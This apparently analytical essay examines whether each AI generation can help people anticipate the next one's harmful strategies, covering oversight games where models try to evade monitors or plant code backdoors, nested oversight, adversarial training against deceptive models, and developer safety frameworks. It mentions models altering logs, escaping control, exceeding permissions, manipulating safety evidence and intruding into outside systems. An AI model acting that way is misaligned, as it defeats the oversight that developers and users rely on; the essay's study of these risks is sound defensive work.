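The staff need weaker models to predict stronger ones, but most research on prediction tests the reverse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) has a good set-up, but it too tests a strong model's predictions about weak ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict how two much smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B, would behave if someone edited their input. It could make up to five calls to tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. It could not try the edits out, since it would then have been running the experiment instead of predicting the result.

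*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how well five models predict other models' answers, with and without those models' explanations. Its main results average over the five predictors, so they don't show whether the capability gap between predictor and target affects accuracy.

The closest evidence to a curve of success against capability gap comes from chess. The strongest version of the chess program Leela agreed with the next strongest much more often than with the weakest, so a weaker version's own move is a worse predictor of the strongest version's exact move as the gap widens. However, this didn't test prediction directly, because the weaker versions were choosing their own moves. The comparison also didn't measure how often the stronger version's move was among the weaker version's top five moves, which would be closer to a threat list.

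No published study seems to have measured how success falls as the capability gap between language models grows. Researchers could test this with a series of models from the same developer. Each older model would read the description of a task, such as one that can't be finished within the permitted limits, and list ten things the newest model might do. Researchers would then run the newest model on the task many times and count how often its action was on each list. They would have to fix the length of the lists and how specific an entry must be. They would also have to score rare and harmful actions separately. If the newest model stops and asks for help in 95% of runs, a list with only that entry would be right 95% of the time but miss all the rare and harmful actions.

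## Can each AI generation prepare people for the next?

A model three generations ahead may be far too capable for N to anticipate, but bootstrapping lets the staff prepare for one generation at a time. N could help them prepare for N+1, and once they understand N+1, it could help them prepare for N+2.

### An argument by induction

Mathematicians prove a statement about every whole number by showing that it holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it also holds for the next. The case for bootstrapping has the same form:

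1. People understand model 1 well enough to know its main harmful strategies and guard against them.
2. Whenever people understand a model this well, it can help them understand the next one equally well, before the next one can do serious harm.
3. So people can understand every later model.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the first premise is already doubtful. Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before releasing it and still did not expect what the model did in the security tests.

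The second premise depends on three conditions. The capability gap must be small enough for the weaker model to be useful. Attacks on safeguards became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker. The assistant must also be trustworthy, because one that omits threats will leave the staff unprepared for the next model. Finally, the staff must have time to finish the work before that model arrives.

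The words "equally well" also matter. If each threat list had 95% of the coverage of the one before, the loss at any single step would be hard to notice, but after ten generations coverage would have fallen by about 40%.

### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones, then calculated how long a chain of such models would keep working. They used four games between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to evade that control.

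In Mafia, one of six players is secretly a killer (the Houdini), who eliminates a player each night. Each day, the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote somebody out. In Debate, two Houdinis debate and a Guard judges without seeing the source text. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it gives a wrong output for one chosen input, and the Guard has to spot that something is hidden in the code.

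Wargames is a story about a fictional AI company. A Houdini plays the company's AI and a Guard plays its monitor. For five simulated months, each sends five actions a month to a third model, which narrates the results and decides at the end whether the AI escaped. In 12% of the transcripts, the narrator named the scientist whom the AI tried to manipulate Dr. Anya Sharma, apparently after a character on a chatbot site.

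Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. The paper measures general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Those ratings are a rough measure of ability because they partly reflect what people like.

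They expected a model's game rating to change in three stages as its general ability increases. At first the model can't play at all, then its rating rises in a straight line, and finally the rating stops rising because the model has mastered the game. Ratings in a counting game went through all three stages. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always moves to 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, so once a model has found this rule, more intelligence doesn't help. If the staff could turn part of their job into a game like this, with a perfect method of checking, N+1's greater ability would give it no advantage there.

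None of the four oversight games offers a perfect method. In Mafia, both Guards and Houdinis improved with general ability, but Guards improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did. More capable Houdinis produced more working backdoors, but each one was about as easy to detect as a weaker model's.

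### Many small steps or a few large ones

In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. The chain fails if any check fails.

Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them, and each can go wrong. Suppose one extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's game rating, whether it plays Guard or Houdini. Let g be the total gap in general ability, n the number of equal steps, and a the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. The chance that every step succeeds is

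$$P(n)=\left(1+10^{(g/n-a)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

With a gap of 1,000 points and an advantage of 400, the results are as follows.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 500 | 36% | 13% |
| 5 | 200 | 76% | 25% |
| 10 | 100 | 85% | 19% |
| 20 | 50 | 88% | 8% |

Five steps are best here. Each further step adds another chance to fail while making the individual steps only slightly safer, because this Guard loses 9% of games even to a Houdini no more capable than itself. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, dividing the gap would lower the chance of success. For a 400-point gap, it would fall from 9% with one step to 6% with two. Bootstrapping therefore needs a task that favours the checker when both sides are equally capable.

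Engels and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the lines they fitted for their four games, using the best number of steps for each. These are the estimates for a total gap of 400 points.

| Game | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would score 50% in Debate, while random players almost never win the other games, so Debate's much better figure is not directly comparable with the rest.

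The researchers calculated these numbers from single rounds between pairs of models and did not run an actual chain. Their 14 models, all from early 2025 or before, spanned 274 points of general ability, so they did not observe a 400-point gap. The models also acted as adversaries only because they were instructed to. I would put little weight on the exact percentages. The finding that results depend on the task seems more reliable, and it counts against the hope that small steps are enough by themselves.

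As with the attacks on safeguards, the Guards faced a model that already existed, so the results don't show how well N could list a future model's strategies.

### How reliability compounds

Even quite reliable steps add up to an unreliable chain. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, and they fail independently, all five succeed with probability

$$0.9^5\approx 59\%$$

For a 95% chance that all five steps succeed, each must succeed about 99% of the time. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the US goal for nuclear reactors of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

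The calculation treats every failure as final, which is too pessimistic if the staff notice some of them. Suppose they catch half of all failures in time and repeat the step until it either succeeds or fails unnoticed. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%, and all five succeed with probability 76%. Noticing that N's threat list was poor may therefore be as valuable as improving the list.

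The 59% figure assumes that the five steps fail independently. If a single flaw would spoil either all five or none, the chain holds 90% of the time. But no later generation will correct a flaw that every generation shares, however often the staff repeat the work. If the generations' errors are unrelated, N+2 might detect what N missed about N+1.

Unlike a lost game, a failure of foresight can be partial. A list that misses a quarter of N+1's strategies may still be enough to prevent serious harm if N+1 never tries the missing ones or some general protection stops them. The staff could then move on to the next generation with N+1's help, although they would be trusting a model they only partly understood.

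### An adversary built from the system under test

The assistant may not have to be weaker than the target. Christiano proposed training a model against an adversary that searches for situations where the model would behave unacceptably, and Hubinger worked out a version where the model itself strengthens the adversary.

Ordinary testing leaves a large gap for such an adversary to fill. Suppose a model has passed n tests without a failure and will then handle m real tasks of exactly the same kind. If every failure rate was equally likely before testing, the chance of at least one failure in use is

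$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After 10,000 clean tests and a million real tasks, that is 99%. A model that waits for the right moment to misbehave is even harder to catch. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Testers can't write that test because they don't know the factors, but the model only has to recognise them once somebody publishes them.

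Christiano's answer was to let the adversary describe a situation without producing it: "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". This is relaxed adversarial training. Hubinger's version scores a described situation by multiplying two probabilities:

$$\text{risk}=P(\text{situation arises in use})\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\text{situation})$$

If a stray password turns up in 20% of N+1's tasks and N+1 misuses it 1% of the time, the risk is 0.2% per task. If a different set of factors turns up in only one task in ten million, but N+1 always does harm when they do, the risk per task is tiny, but with enough customers the harm will occur. Training then penalises the model for the worst situation the adversary can describe.

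Somebody has to estimate the second probability without running the test. Hubinger gives this job to an amplified overseer, a person who can consult copies of the model and use tools to inspect its internal workings. An overseer with the model's own knowledge should know about any signal that could trigger harmful behavior. The overseer's estimate starts high and stays high if some part of the model is unclear, because the overseer cannot rule out danger there. A harmful model therefore passes only if the overseer becomes convinced that it is safe, which is harder to achieve than avoiding detection. Good models must also be transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that they are safe. Hubinger regards finding such a model, without giving up much performance, as the most critical condition.

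But copies of a deceptive model would be deceptive helpers, so Hubinger suggests building the overseer from an older snapshot of the model that people already trust, and using it before the newer ones have drifted too far. If unacceptable behaviour has appeared in the next 64 snapshots, and persists once it appears, the overseer can find where it began in about six inspections by halving the range each time. The developer then retrains from just before that point. This is bootstrapping within a single training run, with much smaller steps than those between N and N+1.

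The main objection, which Hubinger also raised about amplification, is that hiding a problem may be easier than finding it. If developers train a more powerful searcher to compensate, that searcher might be hiding something too, and a third system would have to check it. The target's knowledge helps only if the searcher can extract it. Finding knowledge that a model uses but never states, even to its own copies, requires tools for reading its internal workings that reveal considerably more than conversation does.

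Another objection is that penalising a model whenever the overseer finds a problem could teach it to hide problems from the overseer. Hubinger replies that the overseer only needs to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model isn't trying to fool the overseer, and the danger is the ordinary one that it learns to satisfy the test instead of the test's purpose. This reply is reasonable for a training run that people have watched from the start, but it is much less useful to staff who receive a finished N+1 and have to work out whether it is already hiding something.

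### How long each step lasts

The time available to use each AI generation to prepare for the next has been shrinking. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

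Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

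If AI progress doubles in speed, a developer that releases a model after each fixed amount of progress gives staff half as long to prepare for the next one. If the developer keeps its old release schedule instead, staff have as much time as before, but the gap in capability between successive models doubles.

More frequent steps also use up reliability faster. Engels and colleagues describe this with a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to 50%. If each step fails with probability p and steps come at intervals of τ, then

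$$t_{1/2}=\tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With a 10% chance of failure at each step, the half-life is about 6.6 steps. That is about 3.3 years if a new generation arrives every six months, or about 20 months if one arrives every three months.

A developer may also learn late how little time it has. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of July 15. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time.

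### What a delay buys

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. In November, he added a legal speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), under which a developer that trains a much more capable model would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

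The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled these measures. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if developers kept to it throughout. Anthropic has also delayed one run of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by six weeks. In the group's forecasting model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

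Six weeks shrink to a few days because the rest of the research continues. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly attribute the waiting period's modest effect to researchers continuing to use the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their estimated delays, 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait, come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they do not independently confirm Lifland's. All these estimates depend on how AI research will speed up, which nobody has yet observed over the relevant range.

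If N+1 starts training six weeks later, the staff have up to six more weeks to study N and prepare, even if dangerous capabilities are delayed by only a few days. But researchers will have found better methods in the meantime, so N+1 will probably be more capable than it would have been. The staff will then have a somewhat larger gap between N and N+1 to prepare for, and almost no extra time for the steps after that.

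Critics think the commitments are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the level that matters. At 14 days each, the total wait would be 84 days.

### Does foresight speed up as well?

If AI speeds up safety work by the same factor as everything else, the acceleration need not leave people less prepared. If everything went twice as fast, for example, the staff would have half as many weeks per generation but get twice as much done in each.

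Whether this happens depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a twofold gain in overall progress implies a much larger gain in labour. Progress comes from computing power for training as well as better methods, so methods must be improving two to three times faster than before. Finding methods takes both experiments and labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

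Foresight has bottlenecks of its own. Somebody has to read the threat list, decide which entries matter and watch how customers actually use the model. If AI speeds up a share f of the work tenfold and leaves the rest as it was, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/10}$$

Suppose preparing for a new model takes 12 weeks, and AI makes half of that work ten times faster. Preparation then takes 6.6 weeks. If models start arriving every six weeks instead of every twelve, the staff fall further behind with each one, even though they work nearly twice as fast as before. For them to keep up, AI would have to speed up at least 56% of the work tenfold, or about 74% if models arrived every four weeks.

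Nobody has measured f for threat analysis, and it probably differs a lot between tasks. AI agents quickly reduced known failures that could be scored reliably, but most models did no better than chance at judging safety proposals. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. So the measured acceleration may apply more to building N+1 than to imagining what it could do. Some of the work can't be sped up, such as waiting six months to check a six-month forecast.

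A more capable assistant is faster and can also find threats that the old one would have missed however long it ran, as GPT-6 Astra did on the simulated network where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. But by the time the staff can use that assistant, the next target is already in preparation.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much understanding a short slowdown would produce. Amodei has written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would be much shorter than the year or two Amodei describes.

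The estimates of delay leave out one advantage of a waiting period. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers research on capabilities, so the company can use a new model for safety work from the first day. For two weeks, N+1 could help the staff draw up the threat list for N+2 while the people building N+2 could use only N. But the staff would have to decide how far to trust N+1 within days of its training, with little time to test it.

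## How should developers use AI-generated foresight in their safety rules?

A list of predicted threats prevents harm only if it changes what the developer does. Suppose model N predicts that its successor, N+1, could alter the logs of its own actions. The developer then has to decide whether the prediction is credible, how to respond, and whether the threat is serious enough to delay a release. Companies' published frameworks give little guidance on these decisions because few of them provide for new kinds of threat.

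### What companies promise about unlisted risks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% if its framework doesn't mention a practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. The median score for identifying risks overall was 16%, and the highest was OpenAI's 32%. One criterion is having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Nine companies scored zero on it and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 mention that attacking their own models may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes how.

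OpenAI promised more in an early version of its framework, which set up a dedicated workstream to find and add new categories of risk. OpenAI also acknowledged that its existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive".

Some companies did better at risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a risk could lead to harm. Meta scored 41% for publishing threat scenarios, and xAI scored 31%, partly for setting out five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with AI. But no company clearly commits to updating its risk models with what its red teams find. So if an automated search discovered a new kind of failure, the company wouldn't have to add it to its risk models. Meta comes closest, since it allows for "entirely new risk domains" and promises new tests for them, but its process starts only when a model can help carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end.

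These scores measure written promises, so a company that brainstorms new threats every week in private could still score zero. But written promises have legal weight. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Awkwardly, this fine doesn't apply to a company that fails to look for unlisted risks if it never promised to. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria for risk management, some of which resemble those of Stelling and colleagues.

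Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework before the company rewrote it in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports and says the first one concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique on LessWrong, proposes adding a section called "Risks Not Considered" to explain what the company left out and why. Model N could easily draft candidates for that section. GovAI welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

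In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. This would help staff notice an unlisted threat once it had begun, but the plan doesn't involve AI thinking of threats in advance. Anthropic also recommends that developers be very careful once AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, because those systems might have manipulated the evidence. The same caution applies to a threat list written by N.

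### When to run the exercise, and with which model

The staff know more about N+1 at each stage of its development, but they also have less freedom to change it.

| Stage | What the staff can show the assistant | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A description of N+1 and its planned uses | Training tasks, and which tests to build |
| Before internal use | N+1 itself, and the permissions employees want to give it | Permissions, monitoring, and whether to use it at all |
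| Before release | Records of internal use, and the access customers will have | Safeguards, access and the release date |

If model N predicts that training on tasks with unreachable targets could lead model N+1 to exceed its permissions, the staff can easily remove those tasks before training. If they wait until afterwards, they might have to retrain the model.

The stage before internal use is the easiest to neglect. Anthropic thinks the near-term risk of sabotage by misaligned AI comes mostly from systems that AI companies use heavily themselves. Such a system could influence how the company trains its successors and the evidence about their safety. Yet according to the LessWrong critique, Anthropic must update its Risk Report when it releases a model or within 30 days of creating an internal one. Employees could therefore use a model for weeks before the updated analysis appears. If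 staff drew up a threat list before anyone used the model, they could use the list to set the model's permissions.

N and a model from another company can contribute at every stage. N+1 can contribute once it exists, but it may have an incentive to understate the strategies it would use. A simple precaution is to let N+1 add entries to the list but not remove any.

### People who review with AI help

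Reviewers should not have a stake in the release. Few companies have documented such a role; the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. OpenAI has an advisory group that reviews safety evidence, but the company's leadership can make decisions without it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. A developer could ask outside reviewers to write their own threat lists as well as check the company's.

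The order in which people and AI work may matter as much as who the people are. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering students to find vague, contradictory or otherwise faulty statements in specifications for two video games. Each specification had about 40 statements, about half of them flawed. Every student checked one specification with ChatGPT and the other without it. With ChatGPT, their scores for finding flaws were about 8% lower, and they saved no time. Once they had found a flaw, they judged its seriousness equally well either way.

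The students also seemed to learn less if they started with ChatGPT. Those who first worked alone improved by about 12% in the second session, compared with about 7% for those who first had help. Broccia and colleagues suspect that some students delegated part of the inspection instead of reading closely, and suggest that people finish their own inspection before using the model.

Relying heavily on one small experiment with beginners would be a mistake, especially because the uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap. The students used models from May 2025 and looked for nine kinds of flaw they had been taught, but safety staff also need to find kinds that nobody has described.

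The web-search experiment by Recchia and colleagues gives a second reason to let people work first. Participants grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, even with a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They were right about 74% of the time, or 73% if GPT-4 also suggested what to check. Ten other people who worked without any AI were also right 73% of the time. Two of those ten did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few to show that the AI was useless, but its help produced no obvious gain.

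Once the staff have saved their own list and opened N's, reviewers should judge each entry without knowing who proposed it or how N rated it. This won't remove the bias completely, because reviewers may be swayed by what they guess the model would say, as Recchia and colleagues point out.

### Is a long list worse than a short one?

An AI-generated list of 300 neat entries could give a developer a false sense of safety, but without AI the developer would have a shorter list, written by people who also have blind spots.

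Suppose N+1 could use 40 harmful strategies. The staff alone would name 20 of them, and N alone would name 22. If the two lists are independent, merging them gives about 31 strategies. If the staff instead start from N's list, they might add only three, for a total of 25. Assume that the developer guards against every strategy on the list, and that a general protection, such as restricted internet access, stops half of those not on it.

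| Method | Strategies listed | General protection | Strategies still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 20 | Kept | 10 |
| Staff start from N's list | 25 | Kept | 7.5 |
| Staff start from N's list | 25 | Dropped | 15 |
| Separate lists, then merged | 31 | Kept | 4.5 |

The reply is right if the developer changes nothing else, because even staff who start from N's list leave fewer strategies open than staff working alone. But if the developer drops the general protection because the list is long, 15 strategies are open instead of 10, and the worry is justified. A developer can avoid this danger and still get most of the benefit by not treating a list's length as a reason to relax any general protection.

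### Turning an entry into a trigger

To turn the prediction "N+1 will alter the logs" into a trigger, the staff have to specify what they would observe, how they will look for it and what they will do if they find it. They might write that if N+1 changes or disables a log without being told to, in a test or in internal use, it loses write access to every log until the staff find the cause.

Developers need to word these rules carefully. In February 2026, Anthropic described one threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. A developer could double its researchers' productivity well before it doubled the pace of capability improvements.

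Many entries on N's list will have no test yet. OpenAI and Meta include a risk in their frameworks only if it is measurable and meets other criteria. Cohere leaves out risks from autonomous AI partly because research on them lacks mature methods. Rules like these keep out idle speculation, but they can also exclude new threats, which nobody has had time to learn to measure. For a serious entry with no test, the staff could make one person responsible for building a test by a set deadline. If that person missed the deadline, N+1 would lose the access that the threat depends on.

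A developer can also drop a trigger once it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI published its final framework the following month without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why xAI removed them. They recommend that companies publish their reasons for such changes so that outsiders can distinguish learning from backsliding.

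### Triggers that respond to surprise

A developer could also set a trigger for a rise in incidents that nobody can explain. Intelligence agencies have used a related method since the Cold War to warn of attacks. They decide in advance which signs to watch for, such as a build-up of military equipment, and then look for evidence of them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, apply this method to AI. They propose watching for seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and define six warning levels:

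| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the seven behaviours |
| 1 | Behaviours seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same behaviour |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across different uses, or two behaviours in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three behaviours in one case, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls no longer work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

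The level can rise even if nobody predicted the particular incident. But an incident counts only if it fits one of the seven behaviours, so the scheme could miss a new kind of failure. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that "unknown unknowns" dominate this risk and that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. They also don't say how many incidents count as "widespread", so two companies with the same evidence could choose different levels.

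A trigger based on surprise would instead count incidents that match no entry on the threat list. Suppose the staff normally see two a month and will act if they see six. If incidents occur independently at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of at least six is

$$P(X\ge 6)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

With λ = 2, this is about 1.7%, or one false alarm every five years. If something goes wrong with N+1 and the rate triples, the chance is 55%, so the staff would usually know within two months. But if customers start using N+1 twice as much, λ rises to 4 and the chance is 21%, or a false alarm about every five months. The staff should therefore count incidents per million tasks.

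When such a trigger goes off, the staff won't yet know what is wrong, but they can restrict N+1's access, stop offering the model to new customers, and give N the unexplained incidents as starting points for a new threat list.

This works only for incidents that someone notices. Claude's intrusions into outside systems in 2026 went undetected for weeks or months, and a monthly count would have stayed at zero during that time. The first surprise could also be a catastrophe. To avoid waiting for incidents, a developer could order a new threat list for every new frontier model that is clearly more capable than a chosen earlier one. Anthropic promised a report on sabotage risk under the same condition, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the earlier model. It had decided not to rely only on judging whether its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and in February 2026 it found this increasingly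 hard to rule out.

### Keeping score

A developer that saved its threat lists could find out how good they were. Before each release, the staff would record every entry, the date, who or what proposed it, and how likely they thought it was. A year later, judges would compare the entries with that year's incidents, using the same rules as for testing an old model on later events. If seven of twelve incidents matched an entry, the list would have covered 58% of them. With so few incidents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 85%, so a useful record would take several releases to build. The staff could also count how many of the seven only N had named, which would measure N's value better than the length of its list.

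If the staff judge the list only by incidents, a good list can look bad. If it names 30 of N+1's 40 harmful strategies and the staff block all 30, any harm must come from the other ten, so the list would score zero despite its 75% coverage. The staff therefore also need to count attempts that a protection stopped, and they should include strategies that only tests revealed.

Some developers already do parts of this. NVIDIA describes a repository of possible hazards that it links to its assets. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on its safety goals, and in 2024 it published a list of its own lapses, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late. Neither practice measures whether the company foresaw the right threats. NVIDIA's repository only records hazards, and Anthropic's grades and lapses concern whether it did what it had planned. A company might compare its old lists with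 later incidents without saying so in its framework, but outsiders could trust the result only if someone independent had held the list since before the release.
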